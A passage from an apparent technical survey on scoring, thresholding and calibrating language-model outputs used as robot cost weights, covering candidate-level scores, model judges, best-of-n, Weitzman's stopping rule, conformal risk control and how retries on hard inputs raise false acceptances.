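The experiments tested the method with a single robot and with a mixed group of Crazyflie and DJI Tello drones and SpiderPi Pro and JetHexa walking robots. Motion-capture cameras recorded the movements. Each prompt suits only one platform because the platforms accept different commands. For example, a Crazyflie takes positions and attitudes, while the walking robots take directions for moving across the floor. In the group experiment, CERES went down its ranked list and took every prompt for which a suitable robot was still free. The robots ran in parallel, and the predictor's coefficients changed once per round.

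The results use two measures on prompts held back from training. Mean squared error is the average of the squared prediction errors. R² is the share of the variation in realised scores that the predictions account for, so it is 0 for a predictor that always gives the average and 1 for a perfect one. The table's first row and last column are derived from the published figures.

| Predictor | Mean squared error | R² | Typical error (square root) |
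|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average | 0.0734 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Before any new runs | 0.0642 | 0.1255 | 0.25 |
| Random prompts, one robot, 400 runs | 0.0591 | 0.1954 | 0.24 |
| CERES (λ = 0.1), one robot, 400 runs | 0.0578 | 0.2130 | 0.24 |
| CERES (λ = 0.5), mixed group, 10 rounds | 0.0582 | 0.2075 | 0.24 |

In the mixed group, CERES with λ = 0.5 needed 9 rounds to cut the mean squared error by 9 per cent and 8 rounds to raise R² by 60 per cent from its starting value. Random selection needed 187 and 155 rounds. A stronger competitor, which always picks the prompt furthest from those already evaluated, needed 18 and 15. With a single robot, CERES needed 44 runs to reduce the error by 9 per cent and that competitor needed 51, while random selection never achieved it.

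The absolute values are less impressive than these relative gains. The best predictor in the table leaves about 79 per cent of the variation unexplained, and its typical error of 0.24 is only slightly smaller than the 0.27 from always guessing the average. More data did not help much. R² for the mixed group with λ = 0.5 was 0.2032 after 200 rounds, a little lower than after 10. Careful selection saved a lot of robot time, but after 400 runs it had raised R² only from 0.195 to 0.213.

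A conformal method also put an interval around each prediction, meant to contain the realised score 80 per cent of the time. Actual coverage was between 78.75 and 81 per cent, but an interval can have accurate coverage and still be wide. If the errors followed a normal distribution, an 80 per cent interval around a prediction of 0.7 would extend from about 0.39 to 1, which includes the scores of both the robot that arrived halfway through its run and the one that never moved.

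The prompt alone may not be enough to remove all of this uncertainty. The predictor does not receive the seven weights, so if the language model gives different answers to the same prompt, any resulting difference in performance counts as noise.

### Prompt-level and candidate-level scores

A score computed from the prompt alone is the same for every well-formed candidate, so s and f are equal for a given input. The factor s/f in the odds formula is then 1, and precision stays at a, the rate at which the model produces good candidates.

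A prompt-level score can still help by separating easy inputs from hard ones. Suppose half of all inputs are easy, with a = 0.9, and half are hard, with a = 0.5. If the score separates them perfectly, accepting only the easy inputs raises precision from 70 to 90 per cent but sends every hard input to the fallback. A candidate-level score with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 would give 90 per cent precision on the hard inputs as well, because it can distinguish good candidates from bad ones for the same input.

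Candidate-level predictors take both the candidate and the situation as input. SayCan, a 2022 robot system that Li and colleagues describe, uses a language model to rate each skill on a fixed list and weights the rating by a learned estimate of whether the skill can succeed from the current state. Learned verifiers of robot actions work similarly. In the running example, one could add the seven weights to the predictor's input. The offline search of Wei and colleagues already simulates several lists per task, so it would supply much of the training data.

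The alternative is to keep the prompt-level score and change the prompt between attempts. Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2024), in *Is There No Such Thing As A Bad Question?*, did this for question answering. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite each of 369,837 questions in five ways and then answer all six versions. A question counted as hallucinatory if at least one of the six answers was wrong. HalluciBot, a small text classifier, learned to predict this label from the original question, so it can give a warning before the language model generates anything.

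HalluciBot classified 69.5 per cent of the test questions correctly. That is a modest result, because 59 per cent of the questions were hallucinatory by this definition, so flagging every question would have scored 59 per cent. It caught 83 per cent of the hallucinatory questions, and 70 per cent of its flags were correct. The label is also crude for a system that can retry, since a question with one wrong answer in six counts the same as one with six wrong answers.

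Watson and colleagues also generated several rewrites of each flagged question and kept the one with the lowest predicted risk. They call this best-of-n, but the n items are questions, and HalluciBot never compares answers. It rated about 51 per cent of the flagged questions as safe after this procedure, compared with 30 per cent after a single rewrite. Part of the improvement is automatic, because the same classifier selected and rated the rewrites.

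HalluciBot's headline figure of 95.7 per cent accuracy on multiple-choice questions needs similar care. A question counts as correct if any of several answers is correct. By that standard, rewriting the flagged questions without HalluciBot's feedback reached 92.9 per cent, and one variant with the feedback reached only 90.2 per cent.

A robot's prompt could change in the same way, for instance by adding that larger numbers mean higher priority. But the predictor in the running example was trained on prompts with a single fixed structure, so its score for a reworded prompt might be unreliable.

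### Judgements by another model

A designer with neither a simulator nor a record of earlier runs can use a second model to score outputs. If this model receives only the seven weights and the prompt, it has to infer from the weights how the robot would move. A recording of the motion is easier to judge, but before execution it has to come from a simulator, whose errors add to those of the scoring model.

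*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests how well 13 vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, can judge whether a robot succeeded in each of 2,197 recorded attempts. The models are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77.

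The judges did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved. On assembly tasks, where success depends on contact between parts, none scored above 0.60. The judges tended to rate ambiguous recordings as successes, and longer reasoning did not fix this. Cropping the images to the relevant area improved the best judge by a little over two percentage points. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so a current judge may do better.

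The bias towards success can lower a filter's precision without changing the judge's balanced accuracy. With a = 0.7, a lenient judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.36 gives a precision of 85.4 per cent, while a strict one with s = 0.64 and f = 0.1 gives 93.7 per cent. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Some individual mistakes are obvious. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed, and 5 out of 5 to one that should have put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel.

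Verdicts can also be too coarse to rank candidates. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) had judges label written answers "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure", then converted these labels to 1, 0 and 0.5. With only three possible values, many candidates tie. On one set of maths problems, the best judge was barely better than chance at scoring correct answers above wrong ones. The models they used, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are now outdated.

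### The model's own confidence

The score that takes the least computation comes from the model that wrote the candidate. Software can combine the probabilities that the model assigned to each token in the reply. Bouchard and Chauhan use either the geometric mean, which corrects for the length of the reply, or the minimum. If six tokens have a probability of 0.9 and one has 0.3, the geometric mean is 0.77 and the minimum is 0.3. Neither score needs another model call, but many providers do not give access to token probabilities.

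The score can instead come from agreement between answers, which works with any provider. The system samples more answers to the same prompt and measures how well they match, so it needs extra calls. Bouchard and Chauhan sampled 15 per question. On one set of open-ended questions, 28 per cent of all answers were correct, compared with 63 per cent of those that scored at least 0.6 on the best-performing measure of agreement. Which measure performed best varied between sets of questions.

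Some agreement scores are actually prompt-level scores. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. This gives one number for the whole batch, so it cannot be used to choose an answer. The share of other answers that match a particular answer is a candidate-level score, because it can differ between answers in the same batch.

Lists of cost weights would rarely match exactly, even when they make the robot move in the same way. The system would have to simulate the movements and compare those instead, but once it had simulated them, it could score them directly. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) uses both kinds of evidence for computer security. It checks the consistency of the model's proposed actions against a calibrated threshold, and it gets feedback on their effects from a digital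 twin, a virtual replica of the system.

Confidence is least useful when a model misreads the prompt the same way every time, because the model could then produce similar weights with high token probabilities and so get a high score.

### Ranking against calibration

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, but a threshold compares each score with a fixed number, so the scores themselves must be accurate. Suppose the system samples three candidates whose realised scores would be 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, in that order, with a threshold of 0.70 and a budget of three.

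| Predicted scores | Best-of-n uses | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| exact: 0.50, 0.65, 0.80 | the third | accepts the third |
| 0.2 too low: 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 | the third | accepts none, falls back on the third |
| 0.2 too high: 0.70, 0.85, 1.00 | the third | accepts the first |
| always the average: 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | any of them | accepts none |

The scores in the second and third rows rank the candidates perfectly but have the wrong values. The scores in the last row are right on average but cannot rank the candidates, and a prompt-level score can do no better for a single input.

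Many scores for language-model outputs learn only from rankings. A reward model usually trains on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Under the standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards. Adding 100 to every reward leaves all the differences, and so all the predictions, unchanged. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against reading a raw reward as an absolute measure of quality.

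Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, fix the zero point by letting people reject every answer on offer. Rejection has a reward of 0, so a positive reward means that people would choose the answer more often than rejection. Rho and Lee tested this with a very small model that writes positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier in place of people. The average true score of the selected reviews rose as n increased from 1 to 32. But individual predictions can be wrong even when the zero point is meaningful, and the number of unacceptable reviews with a positive predicted reward also rose, from 104 to 210 over 1,000 prompts.

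The usual accuracy figures for reward models also describe ranking. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order. *RMGAP* (2026) adds a stricter test in which the preferred answer has to beat three others at once. A model with 90 per cent pairwise accuracy and independent errors would pass that test about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in true reward. For example, a robot's reward model could put few pairs in the wrong order and still rank a crash above a safe run.

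The threshold rule needs both properties, because acceptance depends on a score's value and the fallback depends on the order of the scores. A constant error is easier to repair. If all predictions are 0.2 too low, runs with known outcomes will reveal it, and lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.50 restores the right decisions. If the error varies between inputs, no single threshold is right for all of them.

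## Choosing the threshold and the query budget

Given a score, the designer still has to choose the threshold t and the query budget n. Queries take time and money, so the system should stop when another candidate is unlikely to be worth them. Bad candidates can do damage, so the designer may also want to limit how often the system accepts one. These two aims need separate treatment because the harm a bad candidate does is unrelated to the time and money a query takes.

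### Pandora's box

The economics paper *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves the cost problem for a searcher called Pandora, who faces a row of closed boxes. Each box holds an unknown reward drawn independently from a known probability distribution. Pandora pays a fee to open each box, can stop at any time, and keeps only the largest reward found. With a language model, opening a box means sampling and scoring one candidate.

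The solution rests on a reservation value z. Leaving out Weitzman's discount for waiting time, z satisfies

cost = E[max(R − z, 0)]

where R is the reward in the next box and E stands for the average. If Pandora already holds a reward of z, the next box improves on it by R − z when R is larger, and otherwise by nothing. At the reservation value, this average improvement exactly pays the fee.

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a query costs 0.02 in the same units. The next candidate beats z with probability 1 − z, by (1 − z)/2 on average, so

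0.02 = (1 − z)² / 2, which gives z = 0.8

When the best score so far is 0.6, another query raises it by 0.08 on average, four times the query's cost, but when the best score is 0.9, the average gain is only 0.005.

If all the boxes are alike, the best strategy is to open them until a reward exceeds z and, if none does, to take the largest reward found. This is the threshold rule with t = z and the best-candidate fallback. The threshold stays the same through the last query because Pandora can always take an earlier reward, so she has no reason to settle for less as the boxes run out.

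The table applies the rule to the example. Net value is the average score of the candidate used, minus the cost of the queries.

| Budget n | Average queries | Average score | Net value, threshold rule | Net value, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 0.746 | 0.698 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 0.824 | 0.756 | 0.733 |
| 10 | 4.46 | 0.881 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| 20 | 4.94 | 0.898 | 0.800 | 0.552 |

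Best-of-n reaches its highest net value, 0.737, at n = 6. Beyond that, it makes more and more unnecessary queries, which lower its net value. In this model, a larger query budget never lowers the net value of the threshold rule, so n can be as large as the deadline allows.

In Weitzman's main result, the boxes differ, so each has its own z, and Pandora opens the one with the highest z first. In one example, a company can develop a technology that costs 15 and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability, or one that costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The first technology is worth more on its own, but the company should try the second before it, because the first remains available if the second fails. By the same logic, a system with two language models might query an erratic but occasionally excellent one before a steady one.

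All this assumes that the score is the candidate's true value, or at least that predicted scores are right on average at every level. The reservation value also does not depend on how low the scores below it are. In the example, z is 0.8 whether the weaker candidates would slow the robot slightly or drive it into a wall.

### Learning the threshold while sampling

The formula for z requires the distribution of scores, which varies between inputs and which designers rarely know. The stopping rule of Kalayci and colleagues estimates it from the candidates sampled so far. After a minimum number of samples, it fits an exponential curve to the upper half of the rewards and estimates κ, the 99th percentile of rewards for that prompt. It then converts each reward v into a utility

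min(1, 2 / (1 + exp(κ − v)))

so a candidate at the benchmark κ has a utility of 1, and one that is a full point below it has 0.54. From these utilities it calculates a reservation value, deliberately on the high side, and stops when the best candidate reaches it.

In one variant, the user sets the target utility directly. In tests with four language models and two reward models, this variant saved 15 to 35 per cent compared with best-of-n, with the largest savings at the strictest targets.

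*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that rewards follow a normal distribution. Its method updates the estimated mean and spread after every sample and stops when the expected gain no longer justifies continuing. On maths problems, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters averaged 6.5 samples and got 54.0 per cent right, compared with 55.2 per cent for best-of-32. A smaller Llama model averaged 15.8 samples and got 32.8 per cent right, compared with 33.4 per cent for best-of-32.

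These methods save computation, but neither is a good safety filter by itself. Kalayci and colleagues set their benchmark relative to what the model can produce for the prompt. If all of a model's replies misrepresent the user's priorities, even a 99th-percentile reply is a bad list of weights, and the rule will accept it. BEACON stops early when rewards vary little, which also happens when all candidates share a fault. It also needs at least three samples before it can stop, while the fixed-threshold loop in the earlier arithmetic averaged 1.51 queries.

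### Conformal risk control

To bound the error rate, the designer needs cases with known outcomes. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a way to turn such cases into a threshold. The simplest application is a system that samples one candidate per task and either uses it or abstains:

1. Choose a target error rate α, for example 0.05.
2. Collect m tasks like those the system will face, for example 99. For each, sample a candidate, record its predicted score and run it to find out whether it is good.
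3. For each possible threshold, count the false acceptances, which are the bad candidates whose predicted score reaches it.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which (false acceptances + 1) / (m + 1) is at most α.

With these numbers, the threshold may allow at most four false acceptances, since (4 + 1)/100 = 0.05. If there are nine false acceptances at a threshold of 0.70, six at 0.75 and four at 0.80, the procedure selects 0.80.

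The added 1 stands for the next task, whose outcome is unknown, so the procedure counts it as an error. If the designer knew the outcomes of all 100 tasks, including the new one, they could choose the lowest threshold with an average error of at most 5 per cent. If the new task is equally likely to be any of the 100, its chance of an error under that threshold is also at most 5 per cent. The actual threshold is at least as strict, because the procedure assumes the worst about the new task. The bound therefore holds for the actual threshold too, as long as a stricter threshold never causes more errors. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) divides the proof into the same two parts and extends the method to some cases where a stricter threshold can cause more errors.

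The formula also sets a minimum amount of data. Even with no false acceptances, a target of 5 per cent requires 19 tasks and a target of 0.1 per cent requires 999. The 400 single-robot runs in the CERES experiments could not support a target below 1/401, or about 0.25 per cent.

Errors can also be a matter of degree, such as the share of a run that the robot spends outside its permitted region. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) sets out three requirements: the loss must be bounded, a stricter setting must never increase it, and the strictest setting must always meet the target. Abstention meets the last requirement because a system that abstains on every task accepts no bad outputs. The best-candidate fallback may not, because a threshold too high for any candidate to pass sends every task to the fallback.

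As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the guarantee averages over possible calibration sets as well as new tasks. An unlucky calibration set can therefore produce a threshold whose true error rate stays above 5 per cent for as long as the system uses it. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) raises this objection to a related method and aims for a bound that holds with high probability for the particular system deployed.

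For errors that either happen or don't, the Clopper–Pearson method gives such a bound. It finds the highest error rate still compatible with the observed count at a chosen confidence level. For a threshold fixed in advance, four errors in 99 tasks give an upper bound of about 9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. To bring the bound below 5 per cent, the designer needs at least 59 tasks even with no errors, about three times the minimum for the average guarantee.

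### Errors among accepted candidates

The 5 per cent in the example is a share of all tasks, including those on which the system abstains. If the system accepts a candidate on only 20 per cent of tasks, a quarter of the accepted candidates could be bad and the bound would still hold. A designer who cares about precision has to control the error rate among accepted candidates instead.

The share of passing candidates that are bad can rise when the threshold does. If ten candidates pass and one is bad, the share is 10 per cent. If a higher threshold removes five of the good ones, it becomes 20 per cent. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that the guarantee can fail by an arbitrary amount when the loss can rise with the threshold in this way.

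*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) avoids the problem by replacing the ratio with a sum. Each accepted error adds 1 − α and each accepted success subtracts α, so the error rate is at most α exactly when the total is at most zero. With 60 accepted candidates and α = 0.05, two errors give 2 × 0.95 − 58 × 0.05 = −1, which meets the target, while four give +1, which does not. The method also requires every stricter threshold to meet the condition, and adds a safety margin that depends on the number of cases. *LEC* (2025) uses a similar constraint with a correction for small samples, and abstains on every input if no threshold meets the target.

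Some systems need more than one threshold. The running example needs a separate score for staying inside the permitted region. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calibrates several thresholds in order of priority. The first score to exceed its threshold determines the response, for instance abstaining if the output is unsafe or drawing another sample if it lacks variety. The method bounds the losses from these responses, such as how often the system abstains. Within those bounds, it keeps the loss from outputs that pass every filter as low as it can, but it does not bound that loss.

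### Calibrating the budget

A threshold helps little if the model rarely produces a good candidate within the query budget. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) calibrates a rule for when to stop sampling together with a rule for rejecting poor samples. The method keeps adding answers to a set until the set is sufficiently likely to contain at least one acceptable answer.

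*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) splits the task into two stages and allows for questions that the model cannot answer. The first stage samples up to M answers to each calibration question. For each possible budget s, it counts the questions with no acceptable answer among the first s and calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true rate of such questions. The smallest s whose bound is at most α becomes the budget. If even M samples are not enough, the system abstains.

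For example, with 200 calibration tasks, a target of 5 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, at most four tasks may lack a good candidate. If 11 tasks lack one after three samples and four lack one after five samples, the budget is five samples.

The second stage calibrates a filter, using only the questions with an acceptable answer within the budget. Conformal risk control sets an uncertainty limit such that the filter discards every acceptable answer to a question with probability at most β. The two stages together miss with probability at most

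1 − (1 − α)(1 − β) = α + β − αβ

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, this is 14.5 per cent. On a set of trivia questions, five models had average miss rates between 12.5 and 13.8 per cent.

SAFER's first stage suits the threshold rule well because it shows how many queries the model needs before a good candidate is likely to be among them. Its second stage guards against a different error by limiting how often the filter discards every good answer. That works for SAFER because it returns a set of answers to a person, who can ignore the bad ones. A robot can run only one list of weights, and a set with one good list and three bad ones would not help it choose.

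### Calibrating the whole loop

A calibrated threshold is valid only for the procedure that produced the calibration data. If the designer drew one candidate per task, the bound covers a system that draws once, and a loop with retries will accept more bad candidates. Suppose that nearly every candidate for some task is bad and that 10 per cent of the bad ones pass. A single draw leads to a false acceptance about 10 per cent of the time, but a loop of up to five draws leads to one about 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵).

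In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) calibrate on the outputs that pass the threshold. Suppose that four out of ten samples for a prompt pass and that one of the four is bad. Only 10 per cent of single draws are both accepted and bad, but a system that retries until something passes returns a bad output 25 per cent of the time. If a stricter threshold leaves only two survivors, including the bad one, the single-draw rate is still 10 per cent, but the retrying system's rate rises to 50 per cent. Because a stricter threshold can raise the error rate in this way, their method uses an error curve that cannot rise with the threshold. It also gives abstention a small fixed weight on every prompt, so that there is always a possible output.

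The threshold rule has the same difficulty, because raising the threshold can make the system use a worse candidate. If the first candidate is good and scores 0.75, and the second is bad and scores 0.85, the system uses the good one with a threshold of 0.70 but the bad one with a threshold of 0.80. *Conformal Risk Control* addresses this by assigning each threshold the worst loss at that threshold or any higher one.

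To apply this remedy to the threshold rule, the designer samples all n candidates for each calibration task and marks every candidate that scores higher than all those before it. Only a marked candidate can be the first to reach some threshold. A task counts against threshold t if any marked candidate with a score of at least t is bad. With n = 5 and independent draws, each task has about 2.3 marked candidates on average, so calibrating on 99 tasks takes about 226 trial runs instead of the 495 needed to test every candidate.

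Calibration takes even fewer runs if the system always generates n candidates and uses the highest-scoring one, provided that it passes the threshold. Raising the threshold can then only turn an acceptance into an abstention, so one trial run per task is enough. However, always generating n candidates requires more queries in operation. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, instead tests thresholds one at a time from the strictest downwards and stops at the first failure, which works even if the error rate does not fall steadily as the threshold rises.

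*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) applies the principle to a system that translates mathematical answers into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its guarantee covers the complete frozen pipeline, from generating candidates to selecting one. Changing a robot's model, prompt, temperature or query budget would likewise require recalibration. The designer should therefore first choose an n that fits the deadline, then calibrate t at that n. If the reservation value z is higher than the calibrated t, the system can use z, because the worst-case count also covers every stricter threshold.

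### Thresholds that rise with the budget

Rho and Lee adjust the threshold to the number of candidates in a different way. Their reward model includes the option to reject every answer, and zero marks the point where an answer becomes acceptable. Their loop works like the threshold rule, but it generates candidates in batches, checks the best one so far after each batch, and can abstain if none passes.

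With the threshold fixed at zero, the loop mainly saves time. Using two batches of 16 candidates instead of one batch of 32 cut the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, but false acceptances rose from 210 to 225.

To make the loop safer, Rho and Lee raise the threshold with N, the number of candidates generated so far. They first look for hard prompts, on which the model almost never produces an answer with a positive score. F(r) is the share of answers to these prompts that score at most r. The threshold τ for N candidates then has to satisfy

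F(τ)ᴺ = F(0)

Suppose 97 per cent of single answers to hard prompts score below zero. The best of 16 will score below zero only 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶). To bring that back to 97 per cent, the threshold has to rise from zero to the 99.8th percentile of single-answer scores. In the experiment, the threshold was 0.260 for 4 candidates, 0.599 for 16 and 0.748 for 32.

| Method (budget of 32) | False acceptances | Precision | Acceptable answers accepted |
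|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32, threshold 0 | 210 | 88.0% | 95.4% |
| Two batches of 16, threshold 0 | 225 | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Two batches of 16, rising threshold | 63 | 94.3% | 65.7% |

The rising threshold cut false acceptances by 70 per cent, partly because it accepted fewer answers overall. According to the published counts, the share of answers accepted fell from 87 to 56 per cent. The share of bad answers among those accepted fell by about half, from 12.0 to 5.6 per cent. A robot with this filter would use its fallback much more often.

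The method also has no guarantee like that of conformal risk control. Rho and Lee use predicted rewards to identify hard prompts and set the thresholds, without checking the true quality of the answers. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of bad answer, the thresholds will not correct for it. Checking after each batch gives every hard prompt two chances to pass. The numbers may be quite different for cost weights than for film reviews.

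### When no certificate is possible

Sometimes no threshold can meet the target without a lot of abstention. Suppose the model produces one candidate for each of 100 tasks, 30 of the candidates are bad, and at most 5 per cent of the accepted ones may be. Even a perfect score could accept only the 70 good candidates and three or four bad ones. Kotte gives the general minimum. If the base error rate μ is higher than the target α, the system has to abstain on at least

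(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its inputs, which in this case is 0.25/0.95, or 26 per cent. More calibration data or a better statistical test cannot change this. Real scores are imperfect, so the actual share is usually higher.

Retries can lower the minimum abstention rate because they replace bad candidates with new ones. If each candidate independently has a 30 per cent chance of being bad, only 0.3⁵ = 0.24 per cent of tasks have no good candidate after five draws. This is below the 5 per cent error limit, so a system with a perfect score would not need to abstain. But if the model misinterprets one task in ten so badly that every candidate is bad, the minimum is (0.10 − 0.05)/0.95 = 5.3 per cent, however large the query budget.

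Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with target error rates from 5 to 20 per cent. Only 51, 72 or 80 had a threshold that qualified, depending on the statistical test. Thresholds that qualified met their targets on the test data in the main run. The main obstacle was the models' high base error rate. When finding names in news text, a 3-billion-parameter model had an average error of 42 per cent and would have had to abstain on at least 35.6 per cent of inputs to reach a 10 per cent target. A 72-billion-parameter model had an average error of 24 per cent and would have had to abstain on at least 15.6 per cent. All six models are far behind current ones, which should have lower base error rates and so lower minimum abstention rates.

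Combining several scores into one often improved the ranking of outputs slightly, but every target that was reachable with the combined score was also reachable with at least one of the individual scores.

### Calibration cases and closed-loop operation

Conformal guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. Independent draws from the same population satisfy this. The running example can come close, because each run is a separate task, the robot starts afresh, and the weights stay the same during each run. The designer still has to calibrate on the kinds of tasks, floors and robots that the system will encounter.

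The exchangeability assumption is harder to justify when a control loop queries the model during operation. In the greenhouse, each decision affects the next, so consecutive decisions are not exchangeable. Treating each complete run as one case avoids this problem but leaves far fewer cases for calibration.

The filter can also change the situations it has to judge. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) illustrates this with a vehicle and a pedestrian. If new calibration data make the vehicle drive more cautiously, the pedestrian may behave differently, in which case the data no longer describe the situation. Collecting new data changes the driving again. A stricter threshold for cost weights could have the same effect if it made a robot move more slowly among people.

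*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) explains that a threshold calibrated under one controller is not directly valid for the next. The paper corrects for this by adding a margin that depends on how much the change of controller can shift the scores, so a small change needs only a small margin.

Another response is to reweight the calibration cases. If ramps make up 10 per cent of the calibration tasks but 40 per cent of the real ones, each ramp case counts four times, and each of the others counts two-thirds. This requires knowing how much more or less common each kind of case has become. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these methods have been held back because such ratios are hard to calculate, particularly when each case has many dimensions, as a robot's path does.

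The system can also adjust its threshold as outcomes come in. Kotte tested this on 16 transfers, each applying a threshold calibrated on one dataset to another. Both the fixed and the adjusted thresholds missed the 10 per cent target on 14 of them. These were severe tests, since the base error rates on the new datasets were between 40 and 84 per cent. When the shift was milder, with data split by date or source, the fixed threshold failed in 15 of 25 cases and the adjusted one failed in one.

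Feedback was the deeper problem in the severe tests. Kotte proves that no method that ever accepts anything can guarantee its error rate under arbitrary shifts if it receives the outcomes of accepted outputs only. A monitor that also received the outcomes of rejected outputs met the target on all 16 transfers, and on easier data it still accepted 65 to 97 per cent of inputs. A robot normally has outcomes only for the weights it ran, so its designer would need a simulator or separate trials to test the rejected ones.

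## How an unreliable score lets bad outputs through

Even when a score's error rates stay fixed, it can pass mostly good candidates on one input and mostly bad ones on another. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, precision was 95.5 per cent when 70 per cent of the model's candidates were good. Suppose the next task is so unusual that only 5 per cent of the weight lists are good (a = 0.05). Of 1,000 candidates, 45 of the 50 good ones and 95 of the 950 bad ones pass, so precision falls to 45/140, or about 32 per cent.

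### Retries on a hard input

If the system abstains when no candidate passes, a larger budget has the following effect on this input.

| Budget n | Abstains | Uses a good candidate | Uses a bad candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 74.0% | 8.4% | 17.7% |
| 3 | 63.6% | 11.7% | 24.7% |
| 5 | 47.0% | 17.0% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 22.1% | 25.0% | 52.8% |

With five tries, the robot runs a bad list of weights in about 36 per cent of cases, compared with 9.5 per cent with one. Precision is 32 per cent in every row, so the retries do harm by turning abstentions into acceptances, about two-thirds of which are bad. On the easier input, going from one try to five added 32 percentage points of good runs and only 1.5 points of bad ones.

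*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) measured a similar effect on 128 maths problems. It used stored answers from small, old models that fail on most of these problems, and simulated a checker that accepts a chosen share of wrong answers. The budget averaged 16 attempts per problem. A problem left the queue as soon as the checker accepted an answer, which freed its unused attempts for the others.

| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Pythia-1.4B: solved | Pythia-1.4B: falsely accepted | Gemma-2B: solved | Gemma-2B: falsely accepted |
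|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.6% | 0% | 45.5% | 0% |
| 1% | 13.6% | 15.4% | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| 2% | 14.2% | 30.3% | 44.7% | 30.9% |
| 5% | 12.7% | 79.4% | 38.2% | 61.8% |
| 10% | 8.4% | 91.6% | 30.2% | 69.8% |

Whether a checker's false-acceptance rate is low enough depends on how often the model succeeds. Only 1.3 per cent of Pythia's attempts are correct, so even with a checker that rejects 95 per cent of wrong answers, the system accepted six wrong answers for every right one.

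These simulations, like the arithmetic above, assume that the checker works as well on hard problems as on easy ones, which is probably optimistic. Bae also tested real reward models on problems that Llama-3.1-8B solves less than 30 per cent of the time, with thresholds set to accept 5 per cent of wrong answers. A Qwen reward model that rates each step of a solution accepted 54 per cent of the correct answers, so s/f was about 11. InternLM2 Reward accepted 7 per cent of them, so s/f was about 1.4 and a pass was very weak evidence that an answer was right.

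When the average budget rose from 2 to 16 attempts with the Qwen model, the share of problems solved rose from 12.6 to 46.0 per cent, and the share with a falsely accepted answer rose from 7.2 to 38.4 per cent. With InternLM2, the share solved rose from 2.1 to 11.7 per cent, and the share with a falsely accepted answer rose from 8.2 to 53.0 per cent. On the hardest questions in a graduate-level science test, none of nine reward models did noticeably better than chance at scoring correct answers above wrong ones. Newer reward models may well do better, but a designer should measure s and f on hard inputs separately before relying on an average.

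### Easy and hard inputs in the same stream

A deployed system usually receives a mix of easy and hard inputs. Suppose 90 per cent are easy (a = 0.7) and 10 per cent are hard (a = 0.05), with the same s and f for both. The table shows what happens to these inputs over five attempts.

| Attempt | Hard inputs among those that get this far | Precision of candidates accepted at this attempt |
|---|---|---|
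| 1 | 10.0% | 94.0% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 91.9% |
| 3 | 41.6% | 87.2% |
| 4 | 64.3% | 78.0% |
| 5 | 82.0% | 64.4% |

For any single input, precision is still the same at every attempt. Across the mixture, it falls with each attempt because each rejection is evidence that the input is hard. An easy input fails an attempt 34 per cent of the time and a hard one 86 per cent, so each rejection multiplies the odds that the input is hard by 0.86/0.34, or about 2.5. The odds start at 1 to 9 and reach about 4.5 to 1 after four rejections. By the fifth attempt, most easy inputs have had a candidate accepted.

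With a budget of five, overall precision is 91.9 per cent, but 47 per cent of all false acceptances come from the hard inputs, which are only a tenth of the inputs.

Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad run does. If a bad run does c times as much harm as a good run does good, and abstaining counts as zero, an attempt is worthwhile only if the precision at that attempt is above c/(1 + c). For c = 4, the minimum precision is 80 per cent, so the system should stop after three attempts. For c = 8, it should stop after two. For c = 16, the minimum is 94.1 per cent, and even the first attempt does slightly more harm than good.

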